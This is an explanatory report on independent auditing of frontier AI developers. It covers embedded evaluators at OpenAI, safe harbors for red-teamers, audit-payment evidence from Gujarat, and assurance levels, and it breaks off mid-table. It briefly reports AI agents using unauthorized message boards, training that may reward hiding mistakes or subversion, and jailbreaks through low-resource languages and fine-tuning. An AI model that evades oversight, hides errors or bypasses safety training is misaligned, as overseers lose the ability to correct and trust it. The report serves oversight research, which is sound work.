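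If the engineer does explain what happened, the attestation rule still applies. Apollo could ask OpenAI to confirm her account, or look for the gap in the monitoring records. But Apollo has access only for agreed models and periods, so it might not be able to see the relevant records. If Apollo found no independent evidence and OpenAI declined to confirm her account, Apollo could disclose the refusal but could not publish the account as a finding.

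OpenAI has some reason to control such conversations, because the engineer might reveal a trade secret or misunderstand an event she saw only in part. But the employees with the most to report may be the least willing to go through their employer. Even if OpenAI never punished anyone, it might learn who the engineer was before she had explained her concern. After the October dismissals, she might well say nothing. A confidential channel that let Apollo hear her first and involve OpenAI only before publishing would protect the company's secrets almost as well.

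### What METR proposed and what it received

METR had asked for much more access than OpenAI has granted. In July, after the Hugging Face breach, it argued that outsiders investigating serious incidents should be able to run the models involved and analyze their training data. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations into AI agent*, the aim was to find out what motivated the agents and how training had produced those motives. METR wanted independent researchers to lead such investigations or at least review them in depth.

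In October, METR extended this approach to assessments that don't begin with an incident. In its proposal, METR outlined how to estimate the worst outcomes a developer's agents could plausibly cause. Evaluators would ideally have access to code and infrastructure "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have", according to a passage Mother Jones quoted. This would include the training code and the company's simulation tools, so METR could build its own experiments instead of relying on the developer's.

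OpenAI agreed to an alignment assessment by METR that covers misbehavior in one training run, the company's largest reinforcement learning run to date. METR can question checkpoints from the run, read transcripts from training and tests, and examine what the monitors recorded. Within the agreed limits, it sets its own priorities and designs its own searches and experiments. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this scope is "less expansive" than METR's proposal.

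The difference mainly affects what METR can conclude. Even a thorough study of one run can't establish the worst that OpenAI's agents might do, because the most dangerous behavior might come from a different model. But unlike in the Hugging Face investigation, METR can now question the model it is studying. It can also test hypotheses about why the model misbehaved, using checkpoints from before and after the behavior appeared.

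### Whether this is embedded evaluation

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, thinks the access is far too narrow. She told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Assessors who could read them would probably learn things that they wouldn't learn from interviews. They might find an engineer's warning from three months earlier and see who dismissed it, without having to know in advance whom to ask. OpenAI's caution is understandable, since they would also see a great deal of confidential material unrelated to safety, but Altman had promised access like that of ordinary employees, who can use Slack.

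Tomek Korbak, one of the three dismissed researchers, objects to the whole arrangement. He wrote that embedded auditing works only if auditors have an employee's access "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job", and called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise". Mowshowitz agrees that the pilot falls short of the pledge, but he welcomed it because the assessors are credible and nobody had forced OpenAI to invite them. His criticism that assessors are doing contract work is mainly about Goodfire.

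That charge best fits Goodfire, which will help OpenAI improve its models and will report mainly to the people who build them. The Frontier Model Forum would call this work supplementation. The charge fits METR much less well, since METR takes no fee and chooses what to investigate within the training run.

OpenAI replied that no standards exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time, Boise State Public Radio reported. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said it was sharing some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. Both points are fair, and a cautious start makes sense after a year of security failures. But standards were also lacking when Altman made his promise in September, and a month before the pilot, METR had described the access it needed. The lack of standards is therefore a better explanation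 for why the terms differ between assessors than for why they all fall short of the promise.

### OpenAI's reported interest in buying Goodfire

On the day OpenAI announced the pilot, The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire. Altman and other leaders had spoken with the startup several times over the summer while trying to understand their own models' security breaches. SVDaily's *AI Research Lab Goodfire Scores $125 Million* (2026) put Goodfire's February valuation at $1.25 billion, and the purchase price would have been at least four times that.

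According to IT之家's summary of the report, the companies reached no deal because Goodfire's managers thought they could create more value by staying independent and selling to several developers. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* added that Altman was especially interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher now at Goodfire.

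If the report is accurate, Goodfire gave up a large payment to remain independent, which counts somewhat in its favor. But the company that offered $5 billion might do so again, and Goodfire's owners could lose a great deal if Goodfire published something that ended the relationship. Goodfire also plans to sell to several developers, which gives it a reason to keep OpenAI satisfied as a customer, whereas METR can offend a developer without losing a sale.

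Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, invested $1 million in Goodfire in 2025. Goodfire is worth more than $1 billion, so the investment gives Anthropic almost no control. But OpenAI is still letting a company partly owned by a rival see inside its training runs, which gives OpenAI a reason to want strict confidentiality rules.

Talks that ended without a deal may not count as the "significant" business that the researchers' September letter rules out, though readers would still want to know about them. The conflict matters because OpenAI includes Goodfire among its independent assessors and cites the program as support for its commitments under the Accord. It would matter little if everyone treated Goodfire as a contractor helping OpenAI fix its models.

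### Narrow questions and narrow evidence

A narrow scope can make an audit more useful. Six people might be able to determine in four months whether training rewarded one model for hiding its mistakes, and if they got it wrong, someone with the same records could show why. They cannot establish in that time that OpenAI is safe, and a report that tried would probably offer little more than their general impression. A precise claim also makes it harder for OpenAI to advertise a good result as approval of the whole company.

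An evaluator may need broad access to answer even a narrow question. John Steidley of Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behavior, gives the example of a model that performs well on a test of whether it resists being shut down. To learn whether the developer trained the model to pass that test, an evaluator needs the training data and logs, and the answer could be almost anywhere in them. TecnoAndroid reported that Apollo considers employee-level access necessary for a truly independent assessment, including access to records that a developer might prefer to hide.

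The limits on evidence are therefore a more serious problem than the limits on the questions. OpenAI knows its records far better than Apollo does. If it chooses the period, the documents and the employees, it could accidentally exclude the one case that would disprove a claim, and a dishonest company could do so on purpose. For example, the agreed dates of the Hugging Face investigation left out the agents' earliest use of unauthorized message boards.

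METR's alignment assessment avoids some of this difficulty because METR can search freely within a single run. Apollo could benefit similarly if OpenAI let it follow a lead into another model's records or speak with an unlisted employee without involving the company first. Apollo has said its reports will list the questions it could not assess, which should give readers some idea of how often the agreed limits hindered its work.

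## Researchers who test models without an invitation

OpenAI and Anthropic chose every evaluator in their embedded programs. Academics, journalists and hobbyists need only an account to test a released model, but the developer can close that account. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) lists many weaknesses that such outsiders found. Some got past a model's safety training by writing in languages with little training data, and others removed that training through a developer's own fine-tuning service.

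### Bans and legal threats in 2024

In early 2024, the terms of service of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Midjourney and others prohibited much of this research. A researcher testing whether a chatbot will write hate speech has to ask it to, and the terms made no clear exception for such tests. Longpre and colleagues knew that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. They withheld most of the details to protect the researchers' anonymity, so readers can't judge how justified the suspensions were.

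In one public case, Reid Southen, an artist and a coauthor of the paper, had reported that the image generator Midjourney had a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney repeatedly suspended his account without explanation. Its terms also warned users who knowingly infringed copyright that "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You." The warning did not single out researchers, but testing for plagiarism requires trying to make the system copy something.

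Researchers who tested models without permission could be sued under two American laws. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers unauthorized access to computers, and Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act covers breaking the technical locks on copyrighted works. Longpre and colleagues point out that when *The New York Times* sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI described the newspaper's research into its model as hacking. OpenAI said this to defend itself, not to sue a safety researcher, and researchers probably had more reason to fear losing their accounts.

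Some researchers responded by choosing milder tests or by sharing their findings only with close contacts. Longpre and colleagues learned this from informal discussions with other researchers, which left out anyone who had avoided the work. They also noticed that most testing focused on Meta's Llama 2, which people could run on their own computers, and on OpenAI's models, where enforcement was often lax. Companies that enforced their terms strictly may therefore have received less scrutiny.

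### The safe-harbor proposal

Longpre and colleagues published their paper in March 2024 alongside an open letter, which more than 350 people had signed by June (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, 2024). The signatories asked for legal protection for good-faith research and for independent reviewers to handle researchers' applications so that companies could not pick their own evaluators (DailyAI, *Researchers join open letter advocating for independent AI evaluations*, 2024).

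Under the legal safe harbor, a company would promise not to sue anyone who followed its published rules. A researcher would have to test only the permitted systems and avoid harming users or disrupting the service. If she came across other people's data, she would have to stop, report it and delete her copies. Protection would depend on her conduct, so a student would qualify as easily as a professor. At the time, Meta and Anthropic reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide who was acting in good faith. Longpre and colleagues wanted researchers to be able to show their good faith in court instead.

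Such a promise would not prevent criminal charges. In some places it is illegal to generate certain images even for a test. The US Department of Justice announced in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge good-faith security researchers, but a test for bias or hate speech may not count as security research.

The technical safe harbor would protect researchers who follow the rules from losing their accounts. Longpre and colleagues propose two ways to provide it. A university or nonprofit could approve researchers in advance, give them access under its own account and take responsibility for any misuse. The University of Michigan had already served as an intermediary for studies of Meta's social media data. Alternatively, the company could keep its power to suspend accounts but offer a transparent appeal, preferably with independent reviewers. Any researcher could appeal, but her work might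 stop for weeks while she waited. Advance approval avoids that interruption, but a company that accepts only a few partner institutions would still largely control who gets access.

### Protections since 2024

OpenAI extended its safe harbor to academic research on model safety after reading a draft of the proposal, though Longpre and colleagues found the new scope somewhat ambiguous. Their own summary, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, adds that the developer Cohere allowed stress tests but made no explicit legal promise. In February 2025, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* reported that none of seven leading developers yet offered comprehensive protection.

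In January 2026, HackerOne, a company that runs programs for reporting security flaws, published a standard safe harbor for AI research (HackerOne, 2026). CyberScoop reported that it covers AI safety and unintended behavior. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* presents it separately from an older statement for conventional security research, so a company that protects people who probe its servers does not necessarily protect people who jailbreak its chatbot. Neither statement helps researchers unless the company whose system they are testing adopts it.

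In June 2026, OpenAI was encouraging "responsible vulnerability research" on its security page. It invited people to report vulnerabilities, bugs and security flaws, and paid rewards for some reports. A researcher studying whether ChatGPT flatters its users could not tell from that wording alone whether the invitation included her.

### When to publish a flaw

Under the 2024 proposal, a researcher who finds a flaw reports it promptly to the developer and keeps the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. The researcher may then publish them unless publication would be illegal. The rule comes from software security, where the delay gives a company time to repair a fault before attackers learn about it. Many AI researchers had no such routine, and Longpre and colleagues found wide disagreement over whether to notify a company before publication and whether to release the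 prompts that had exposed a flaw.

The 90-day rule suits a jailbreak that produces instructions for a weapon better than it suits bias. If a chatbot gives worse career advice to women, keeping this secret withholds nothing useful from attackers, and users keep getting the advice without knowing it is biased.

Models also differ from ordinary software in ways that complicate the rule. A developer may need to retrain a model to correct a fault, and retraining may only make the fault rarer. The same jailbreak can work on several companies' models. A researcher who tells only one developer leaves the others exposed when she publishes, but each extra company she tells could leak the method. A neutral body that received reports and alerted every affected developer would at least spare her from working out whom to tell.

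### Misuse, copying and shallow access

One objection to a safe harbor is that criminals would claim to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues reply that it would protect only people who could show afterward that they had followed the rules. This works well for lawsuits, because a court can examine what someone did, but less well for bans. A company that sees a user asking how to make a pathogen more contagious has to decide quickly whether to cut off access, and it can't wait 90 days to find out whether the user reports a flaw. Advance approval by a university would help, but the researcher would then need someone's permission before testing.

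Competitors could also exploit a safe harbor by sending a model huge numbers of questions and training their own models on the answers. Developers may struggle to distinguish this from a safety study. They could limit queries and forbid researchers to train competing models on the results, and the institution that held the account could check that researchers complied.

The privacy rules might hinder some research. A researcher who tries to make a model repeat its training data may uncover a real person's address. If she must stop at once and delete everything, she protects that person but can't measure how often the model leaks such data. She would need the developer's agreement to keep a count of the leaks without keeping the personal details.

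Researchers would still have only black-box access, and they may not know what they have tested. When a chatbot refuses a request, the refusal might come from the model, a separate filter or the website. The company may also replace the model halfway through the study. Uninvited testers are therefore unlikely to be able to answer a question like Apollo's about whether training rewarded subversion.

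The legal promise seems worth making, since the developer gives up only its right to sue people who obeyed its own rules. Protection from bans is harder to grant safely, so a company could reasonably begin with appeals and approval by universities.

### Studying conversations without reading them

Uninvited researchers can't see how other people use a model. They can study public collections of conversations, but these contain a lot of casual use. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes an August pilot in which the company tried to share better data without showing anyone's conversations. Anthropic invited three groups it already knew, so the pilot was not open access.

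Stanford's Social and Language Technologies Lab asked how people work with AI, Oxford's Human Information Processing Lab asked how they feel while using it, and METR asked how much time coding agents save. Each study used about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. METR's came from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and the others came from the ordinary Claude chatbot. Anthropic excluded customers on business plans and those who connect through the API, so the studies missed much of Claude's commercial use.

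A team wrote questions to ask about every conversation, such as "What type of guidance is this person asking for?" Claude read the conversations and answered the questions. Anthropic's software grouped similar answers to open-ended questions, and Claude wrote a short description of each group. The software counted the answers to multiple-choice questions. It also dropped groups with too few conversations or users. The team received the descriptions and counts but could not open a conversation to check whether Claude had understood it.

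The teams first tried their questions on WildChat, a public dataset whose conversations they could read, to catch bad wording. Some questions that did well there still produced misleading categories when Anthropic ran them on Claude conversations. By then the teams could no longer revise them, whereas Anthropic's own researchers refine their questions over several weeks. Anthropic withheld all the answers to one of Oxford's questions because it suspected that the wording had misled Claude.

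Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) also warns that Claude, when asked what went wrong in a conversation, will find something even when nothing did, and may describe ordinary legal guidance as "uncredentialed legal advice". An earlier check found that about 3 percent of conversations did not clearly fit the description of their group, but it covered only topics, not Claude's judgments about its own behavior or a user's feelings.

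This particularly affects the Oxford study, in which Claude judged both its own behavior and the user's mood. Early results suggest that people pushed back when Claude refused or disagreed and seemed satisfied when it simply helped, but the way Claude summarizes conversations may account for some of the link. METR partly guarded against this kind of error by comparing Claude's estimates of how long tasks would take with known times from an earlier study of developers, and the two were correlated. METR's preliminary finding is that newer models save more time.

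The Stanford lab found that in more than half of the conversations, people delegated consequential work to Claude, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly kept such work for themselves. In nearly three-quarters of the conversations, the user set the direction and Claude assisted.

Anthropic could review the studies on four grounds: users' privacy, information that could help people break its usage rules, its own confidential information, and accuracy. Before handing over the results, its staff read every group description and altered or removed 1.8 to 3.3 percent of the groups in each study, not counting the withheld Oxford question. The affected groups described how users had evaded Claude's safeguards, and Anthropic told the teams why it had made the changes. The teams then had about 60 days to analyze the results and share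 a draft. Anthropic requested some corrections to their accounts of its method, but the teams were free to publish conclusions it disliked. It also released the data the teams had received, so others can repeat their analysis, but not the earlier step in which Claude read the conversations.

"Confidential information" is a broad ground for review. Anthropic removed little in this pilot, but it might remove far more from a study of how it trains its models, because competitors would probably find that information more useful than data on how customers use a chatbot.

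The privacy protections worked fairly well. Anthropic gave a team at Imperial College London two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits to try to identify users from the results. The team identified nobody, but linked one group of conversations to a popular open-source project. Anthropic plans to require larger groups in future studies.

The pilot was slow and took a lot of staff time, and Anthropic paid for the analysis. The company has invited other researchers to register their interest, but as of August it had not decided how far it could expand the program.

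### Which harms developers and outsiders report

Developers and outsiders also tend to report on different harms. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 reports that developers released with their models and 248 later sources, most of them by third parties. It scored how much detail each gave about seven social effects, from 0 for no mention to 3 for a full account. Developers averaged 0.77 and third parties 2.64.

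These averages exaggerate the gap. Reuel and colleagues found the third-party work by searching for each topic, so they found papers that discussed it in detail, but they scored every developer's report on all seven topics. The scores also measure detail rather than quality. They excluded joint evaluations with METR, Apollo and the UK institute. Those evaluations mostly concern other dangers, such as biological weapons, so the comparison can't show who tests better for those dangers.

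The scores still show what the developers tend to leave out. The table gives average scores for reports that four of the developers released with their models.

| Developer | Bias | Sensitive content | Environmental costs | Privacy | Data and moderation labor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1.22 | 1.33 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.00 |
| Google | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.13 | 1.27 | 0.67 |
| Meta | 1.50 | 1.75 | 2.75 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
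| OpenAI | 1.47 | 1.29 | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

Sensitive content, such as hate speech, was the most consistently reported topic across developers and outsiders. Interviewees at AI developers told Reuel and colleagues that companies worry such content could damage their reputation. Developers' reporting on environmental impact has fallen sharply, from an average score of 2.25 for the four models in the sample from the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 for the 11 from the same quarter of 2025. One interviewee at a for-profit developer said the environment had become "a touchy subject". Another said that bias was something "we downplay" in the current political climate. Reuel and colleagues conducted only 10 interviews, but the comments suggest that developers choose to neglect some topics.

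Uninvited researchers can fill part of this gap, since they can test for bias with an ordinary account and don't need anyone to commission the work. But they focus mostly on popular American and Chinese models, so less prominent ones may go largely unexamined. They also can't learn from a chatbot's answers how much its developer pays the people who label its training data. Only about 8 percent of the developers' reports mentioned this labor, and third parties had published almost nothing about it. Environmental impact is also hard to estimate from outside. Power consumption depends partly on where a data center is, and one interviewee said some providers of computing power won't disclose even the zip code.

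## An experiment in India on who pays the auditor

Uninvited researchers can't see enough to audit a frontier developer. The outsiders who see more depend on the developer, which chooses them and, in Accenture's case, also pays them. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues studied a similar arrangement in a two-year trial in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They changed who chose and paid the auditors of polluting plants, then checked whether the auditors became more honest.

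### The usual system in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat has about 5 percent of the country's population but produces 19 percent of its manufacturing output, and it contained the country's two most polluted industrial clusters. In 1996 the state's High Court began requiring highly polluting plants to submit an environmental audit every year. Under this rule, the plants in the trial had to hire and pay a private audit firm. The firm's staff visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and sent a report to the plant and the state regulator.

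The system had strict safeguards on paper. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, and a firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. The regulator could strike off an auditor for filing a false report. It could also close a plant that filed no report, or cut off its water and electricity.

The prices suggested that many auditors were not doing proper audits. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, or about $200. Plants that disclosed their payments had paid about 24,000 rupees on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the trial, cost roughly 40,000. The regulator trusted the reports so little that it barely reviewed them.

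### What the researchers changed

The trial included all 473 plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions that needed an audit from a private firm. Duflo and colleagues randomly chose 233 of them for a reformed system and left the other 240 under the usual one.

Under the reformed system, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, so a plant could not choose a lenient auditor or dismiss a strict one. They paid auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees per plant from a central pool of money they had raised. Staff from engineering colleges repeated 20 percent of the auditors' readings during unannounced visits, typically about 10 days after the original visit. These colleges never audited plants in the trial, so none of the plants were clients they might want to please.

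In the second year, the researchers also paid auditors for accuracy. For each pollutant, they calculated

difference = (auditor's reading − repeat reading) / standard deviation of the repeat readings

The standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary, and dividing by it puts all the pollutants on the same scale. The researchers averaged the differences separately for water and air pollutants, then averaged the two results. An auditor whose readings all matched the repeat readings would score 0. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average fee at 45,000.

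### False reports and pollution

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some plants under the usual system, whose auditors did not expect the checks. For airborne particles, the auditors had put 73 percent of these plants between 75 and 100 percent of the legal limit, low enough to pass without looking suspicious. The colleges found only 19 percent in that range. They found 59 percent of the plants over the limit, compared with 7 percent in the auditors' reports.

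Across all the pollutants, the auditors falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as within the limit. The reform reduced these false reports by about 80 percent, but auditors under the new system still reported too many particle readings just below the limit.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when they worked under the reform. The improvement is therefore unlikely to have come from more honest firms joining the new system. Duflo and colleagues also compared these firms' readings directly with the repeat readings and found a difference in the same direction, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out chance.

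The plants also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the reform than at the others. Part of this difference comes from a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and it shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers cap the highest readings. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and air pollution hardly changed.

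The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The rise was small because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts and often remained over the limit. Those plants had the most to lose from an accurate report. The regulator threatened to close the plant or ordered its power cut off in over 70 percent of cases where its own inspectors found pollution at more than 10 times the limit, but in less than 10 percent of cases where pollution exceeded the limit by less than half. Honest audits therefore reduced pollution mainly where the regulator was likely to punish it.

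### Why the parts can't be separated

Every plant under the reform got a randomly assigned auditor, central payment and repeat checks together, so the trial can't show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each part separately, and they expected some parts to fail on their own. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would bring an auditor work even if someone else paid the bill. An auditor could also take both the higher fee and a bribe if nobody repeated the readings.

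A higher fee alone would have been a weak incentive to take real measurements. Duflo and colleagues estimate that an auditor who started taking them would have spent about 26,000 rupees more per plant, while the reform raised the average payment by only 21,000.

There is some evidence about the reform's individual parts, though it does not come from random assignment. Reported pollution under the reform had been falling during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when auditors began to receive pay for accuracy. Nothing similar happened under the usual system, so the bonus probably made auditors more honest. Repeat checks may have helped separately from the bonus. Near the end of the trial, audit firms whose readings had recently been rechecked reported more accurately at plants under the usual system, perhaps because they realized that someone might check those readings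 too.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate the benefits of the reform at $7,300 per plant and its costs at $1,300. But the trial lasted only two years, and they acknowledge that the colleges might eventually have colluded with the auditors.

### Arthur Andersen and the rules after Enron

The auditors in Gujarat were small firms selling cheap reports, but a large auditor with a reputation to protect can also fail. Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, failed to stop the fraud at Enron. It stood to lose its consulting fees from Enron if the two fell out over the accounts. Its reputation eventually suffered and the firm collapsed in 2002, but too late to protect Enron's investors.

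The United States responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. It put the auditors of listed companies under a new nonprofit oversight board, which decides who may audit, investigates bad work and sets fines. The law and later rules also restricted what other services auditors could sell to the companies they audited. Three former heads of the country's financial regulator also wanted to make companies change auditors periodically, but Congress did not adopt this, and companies continued to pay their own auditors.

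The evidence on whether these rules worked is mixed. Brundage and colleagues cite research suggesting that audits improve when the lead auditor has to sign the findings, and that publishing the terms of an audit may also help. But they also write that financial auditing had become "rubber stamping" before the 2008 crisis, six years after the law passed. If they are right, oversight and limits on consulting did not solve the problem. Unlike the Gujarat experiment, the law had no randomly chosen comparison group, so it is hard to tell how much worse audits would have been without it.

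Credit rating agencies, which judge how likely borrowers are to repay, allow a more direct comparison of payment arrangements. Duflo and colleagues describe research by Strobl and Xia on two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by those companies and the other by investors. The two agencies' ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies had more business at stake.

### What carries over to AI

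Duflo and colleagues believe that auditors have poor incentives to tell the truth wherever the company they audit hires them, but caution that their results may not apply outside Gujarat's pollution audits. The same basic conflict of interest clearly exists in AI, though the reform would be harder to copy there.

The experiment relied on having many interchangeable auditors. It used 42 audit firms in the first year and 34 in the second, and more firms wanted to join the reform than it needed. Brundage and colleagues estimated that specialized organizations had only a few hundred full-time staff evaluating the safety of frontier AI. These organizations also have different skills, so a random draw might send SecureBio's biosecurity specialists to look for deception. A neutral body could instead draw from a short list of evaluators qualified for the question. It would probably need to assign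 them for several years, as Duflo and colleagues suggest when an auditor needs a long time to learn about a client.

The auditors in Gujarat also measured the same pollutants at every plant, so a flat fee covered roughly the same work each time. An AI audit might involve a week of queries or months of reading training records, so an evaluator paid a flat fee would earn more per hour by doing less.

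Paying for accuracy would be harder still. The colleges could measure the same chimney a few days later and treat the result as the truth. Nobody has a comparable measure of whether a model would sabotage its developer's work. A second evaluator could repeat some of the tests on a saved copy of the model, which would catch invented results and careless mistakes. But if both evaluators used the same inadequate test, they would reach the same wrong conclusion.

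Another way to check auditors would be to plant a fault and see whether they report it. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal of this kind, and Marks and colleagues showed with an auditing game in 2025 that researchers can do it with a language model. The check would work only if the auditor could not distinguish the altered model from a real one, and the faults would have to be subtler than those METR criticized as too easy to find.

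The biggest difference is that an AI developer has more control over the evidence. A plant in Gujarat knew when its auditor would visit and could run its filters that day, but it could not prepare for an unannounced repeat check. An AI developer controls the model, the logs and the computers anyone would use to repeat the test. If it gave two evaluators the same incomplete records, the second would confirm the first one's mistake.

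Changing the auditors' incentives also did not get more plants to take part. In each of the two years, about 30 percent of the plants under the reform filed no audit, about the same share as before, even though they risked closure under the law. AI developers that volunteer for audits have less reason than these plants to agree to a stricter one.

### Four levels of assurance

Developers control the evidence, so Brundage and colleagues grade audits by how much the auditor must take on trust. The table summarizes their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) and when they thought each could be ready.

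| Level | Typical length | Main evidence | What could escape notice | Ready, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box tests of several versions of a system; company statements; interviews with key staff | Undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment | Already |
| AAL-2 | At least several months | Grey-box tests; samples of logs and training data; wider interviews; repeats of some company tests | Hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
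| AAL-3 | Several years | White-box access to all models; authority to examine any system or decision | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Checks built into the hardware; surprise inspections; several independent audit teams | Entirely new ways of cheating | Possibly late 2027 |

They recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The estimates for AAL-2 and above assumed substantial investment. METR's 11-week study of AI acceleration at Anthropic had some features of AAL-2, including staff interviews and records of computing power, but it examined only one risk.

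An auditor at AAL-1 could report that she found no dangerous ability in the system she tested. At AAL-3 she might be able to say that the company had not done any large training runs without her knowledge. AAL-4 would be strong enough to check an arms-control-style agreement between countries that distrust each other.

The labels should help readers who might otherwise take any audit as proof that a company is safe. But the levels mostly describe what an auditor could find. The auditors in Gujarat had the access to measure what came out of the chimney, and many of them apparently didn't. An AI auditor with white-box access could also leave out what she found.

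### Rules for independence

For this reason, Brundage and colleagues combine the levels with rules on independence. An auditor's pay should not depend on her findings. Lead auditors should own no shares in the developer, and other team members should disclose any they own. Audit firms should keep auditing separate from consulting, which would have ruled out Andersen's arrangement with Enron. People should observe a cooling-off period before moving between developers and auditors. Standard contracts would make it harder for a developer to shop for the auditor with the most convenient terms.

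Audit firms should also avoid relying too heavily on one client. Other industries often set the limit at 10 or 15 percent of a firm's annual fees. A specialist in frontier AI would find it difficult to stay under that limit, since a firm with four clients of equal size would get 25 percent of its fees from each. Brundage and colleagues therefore suggest that AI may need a higher limit, though firms could also take on work outside frontier AI.

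They want a body like the American oversight board to inspect the auditors and, if necessary, withdraw their accreditation. The regulator in Gujarat could already strike off dishonest auditors, but it needed reliable evidence of who was dishonest. An oversight board for AI would also have to repeat some of the auditors' work, not just read their reports.

The results from Gujarat suggest that changes to how auditors are paid should come early. The usual system there already had certification, a limit on consecutive years and a threat of expulsion, yet false reports were still common. Brundage and colleagues called for progress toward other payment models by the end of 2026, but they would firmly require funding from a source other than the developer only at AAL-3 and above. This leaves the conflict of interest in place for the audits that developers can buy now.

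### How AI evaluators are paid

The table compares what an evaluator might lose by publishing something unwelcome, depending on who pays it.

| Who pays | Example | What the evaluator could lose |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Accenture at Anthropic | The next contract |
| Donors | METR | Future donations |
| A government | UK AI Security Institute | Its budget, if ministers change their priorities |
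| Insurers | A proposal | Work from insurers, particularly if it underestimates a risk |
| An industry levy or regulator's fund | A proposal; Gujarat's central pool is similar | Its place on the list of approved evaluators |

METR, which takes no payment from developers, also refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies and donations made at their direction. The supporters it lists include several foundations, individual donors, the UK institute and the Audacious Project, which provided its first large-scale funding. METR earns a small part of its income by advising the European AI Office, which oversees the EU's rules for general-purpose AI.

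METR is also well funded for a small nonprofit. In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR estimated that each of its main lines of work could make good use of about $5 million in 2026. The following August, it announced about $71 million in commitments, which would cover about 14 such budgets, though these are pledges rather than cash.

Donors can still influence an evaluator. People who fund research on the dangers of AI may be more interested in alarming results than in reassuring ones, whereas developers prefer reassuring ones. METR's *Why donate?* cites a wide range of donors as METR's protection against such pressure. This is sensible, because losing one of 20 donors would hurt an evaluator less than losing its only one. By contrast, the research institute Epoch AI received $22.7 million from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving in October 2026, according to Epoch AI's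 *Funders*. Although Epoch AI is not an auditor, an evaluator that relied on one donation of that size would have to think carefully before offending the donor.

METR still relies on developers for computing power. METR's *Featured Research* names Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI among the companies that have given it access and tokens, or free use of their models. A developer could end this support without formally ending its cooperation. METR might be able to buy tokens with its new funds, but it can't buy access to an unreleased model that the developer won't share.

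Government funding keeps an auditor from depending on developers or donors, and it can pay for a much larger organization. Brundage and colleagues put the UK institute's annual funding at £66 million. But a government that wants to attract AI companies may not welcome a report that embarrasses them, and a later government may spend the money on something else.

Insurers have a better reason to want accurate audits, because they lose money if an auditor underestimates a risk they cover. Brundage and colleagues think that payment by insurers or regulators deserves particular attention. However, an insurer probably isn't concerned about losses above its policy limit. It might pay for a careful study of whether a model leaks customers' data but care less about a catastrophe too large for any insurer to cover.

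An industry levy would be closest to the central pool in Gujarat. Developers would still supply the money, but none of them could withhold an auditor's fee over a bad report. They might dispute the size of the levy, a problem the Gujarat trial avoided because the researchers raised the money themselves. Someone other than the developers would also have to assign the auditors. Otherwise each developer could use the shared money to hire whichever approved auditor it expected to be most lenient.

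## Laws and public bodies that decide who may audit

The researchers in Gujarat could assign auditors because they ran the reformed scheme. Only a government could impose such an arrangement on every frontier AI developer. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have begun to require outside checks, but they have mostly let developers choose who carries them out.

### The rules in December 2026

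The EU's rules are in force, while Illinois and California have passed laws that take full effect later. The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is still a bill. It has two columns in the table because it would require a yearly audit of large developers and a stricter, continuing assessment of the largest.

| | EU AI Act and code of practice | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 and AB 1405 | FRONTIER Act, yearly audit | FRONTIER Act, continuing assessment |
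|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force | Signed July 2026 | Signed September 2026 | Not passed | Not passed |
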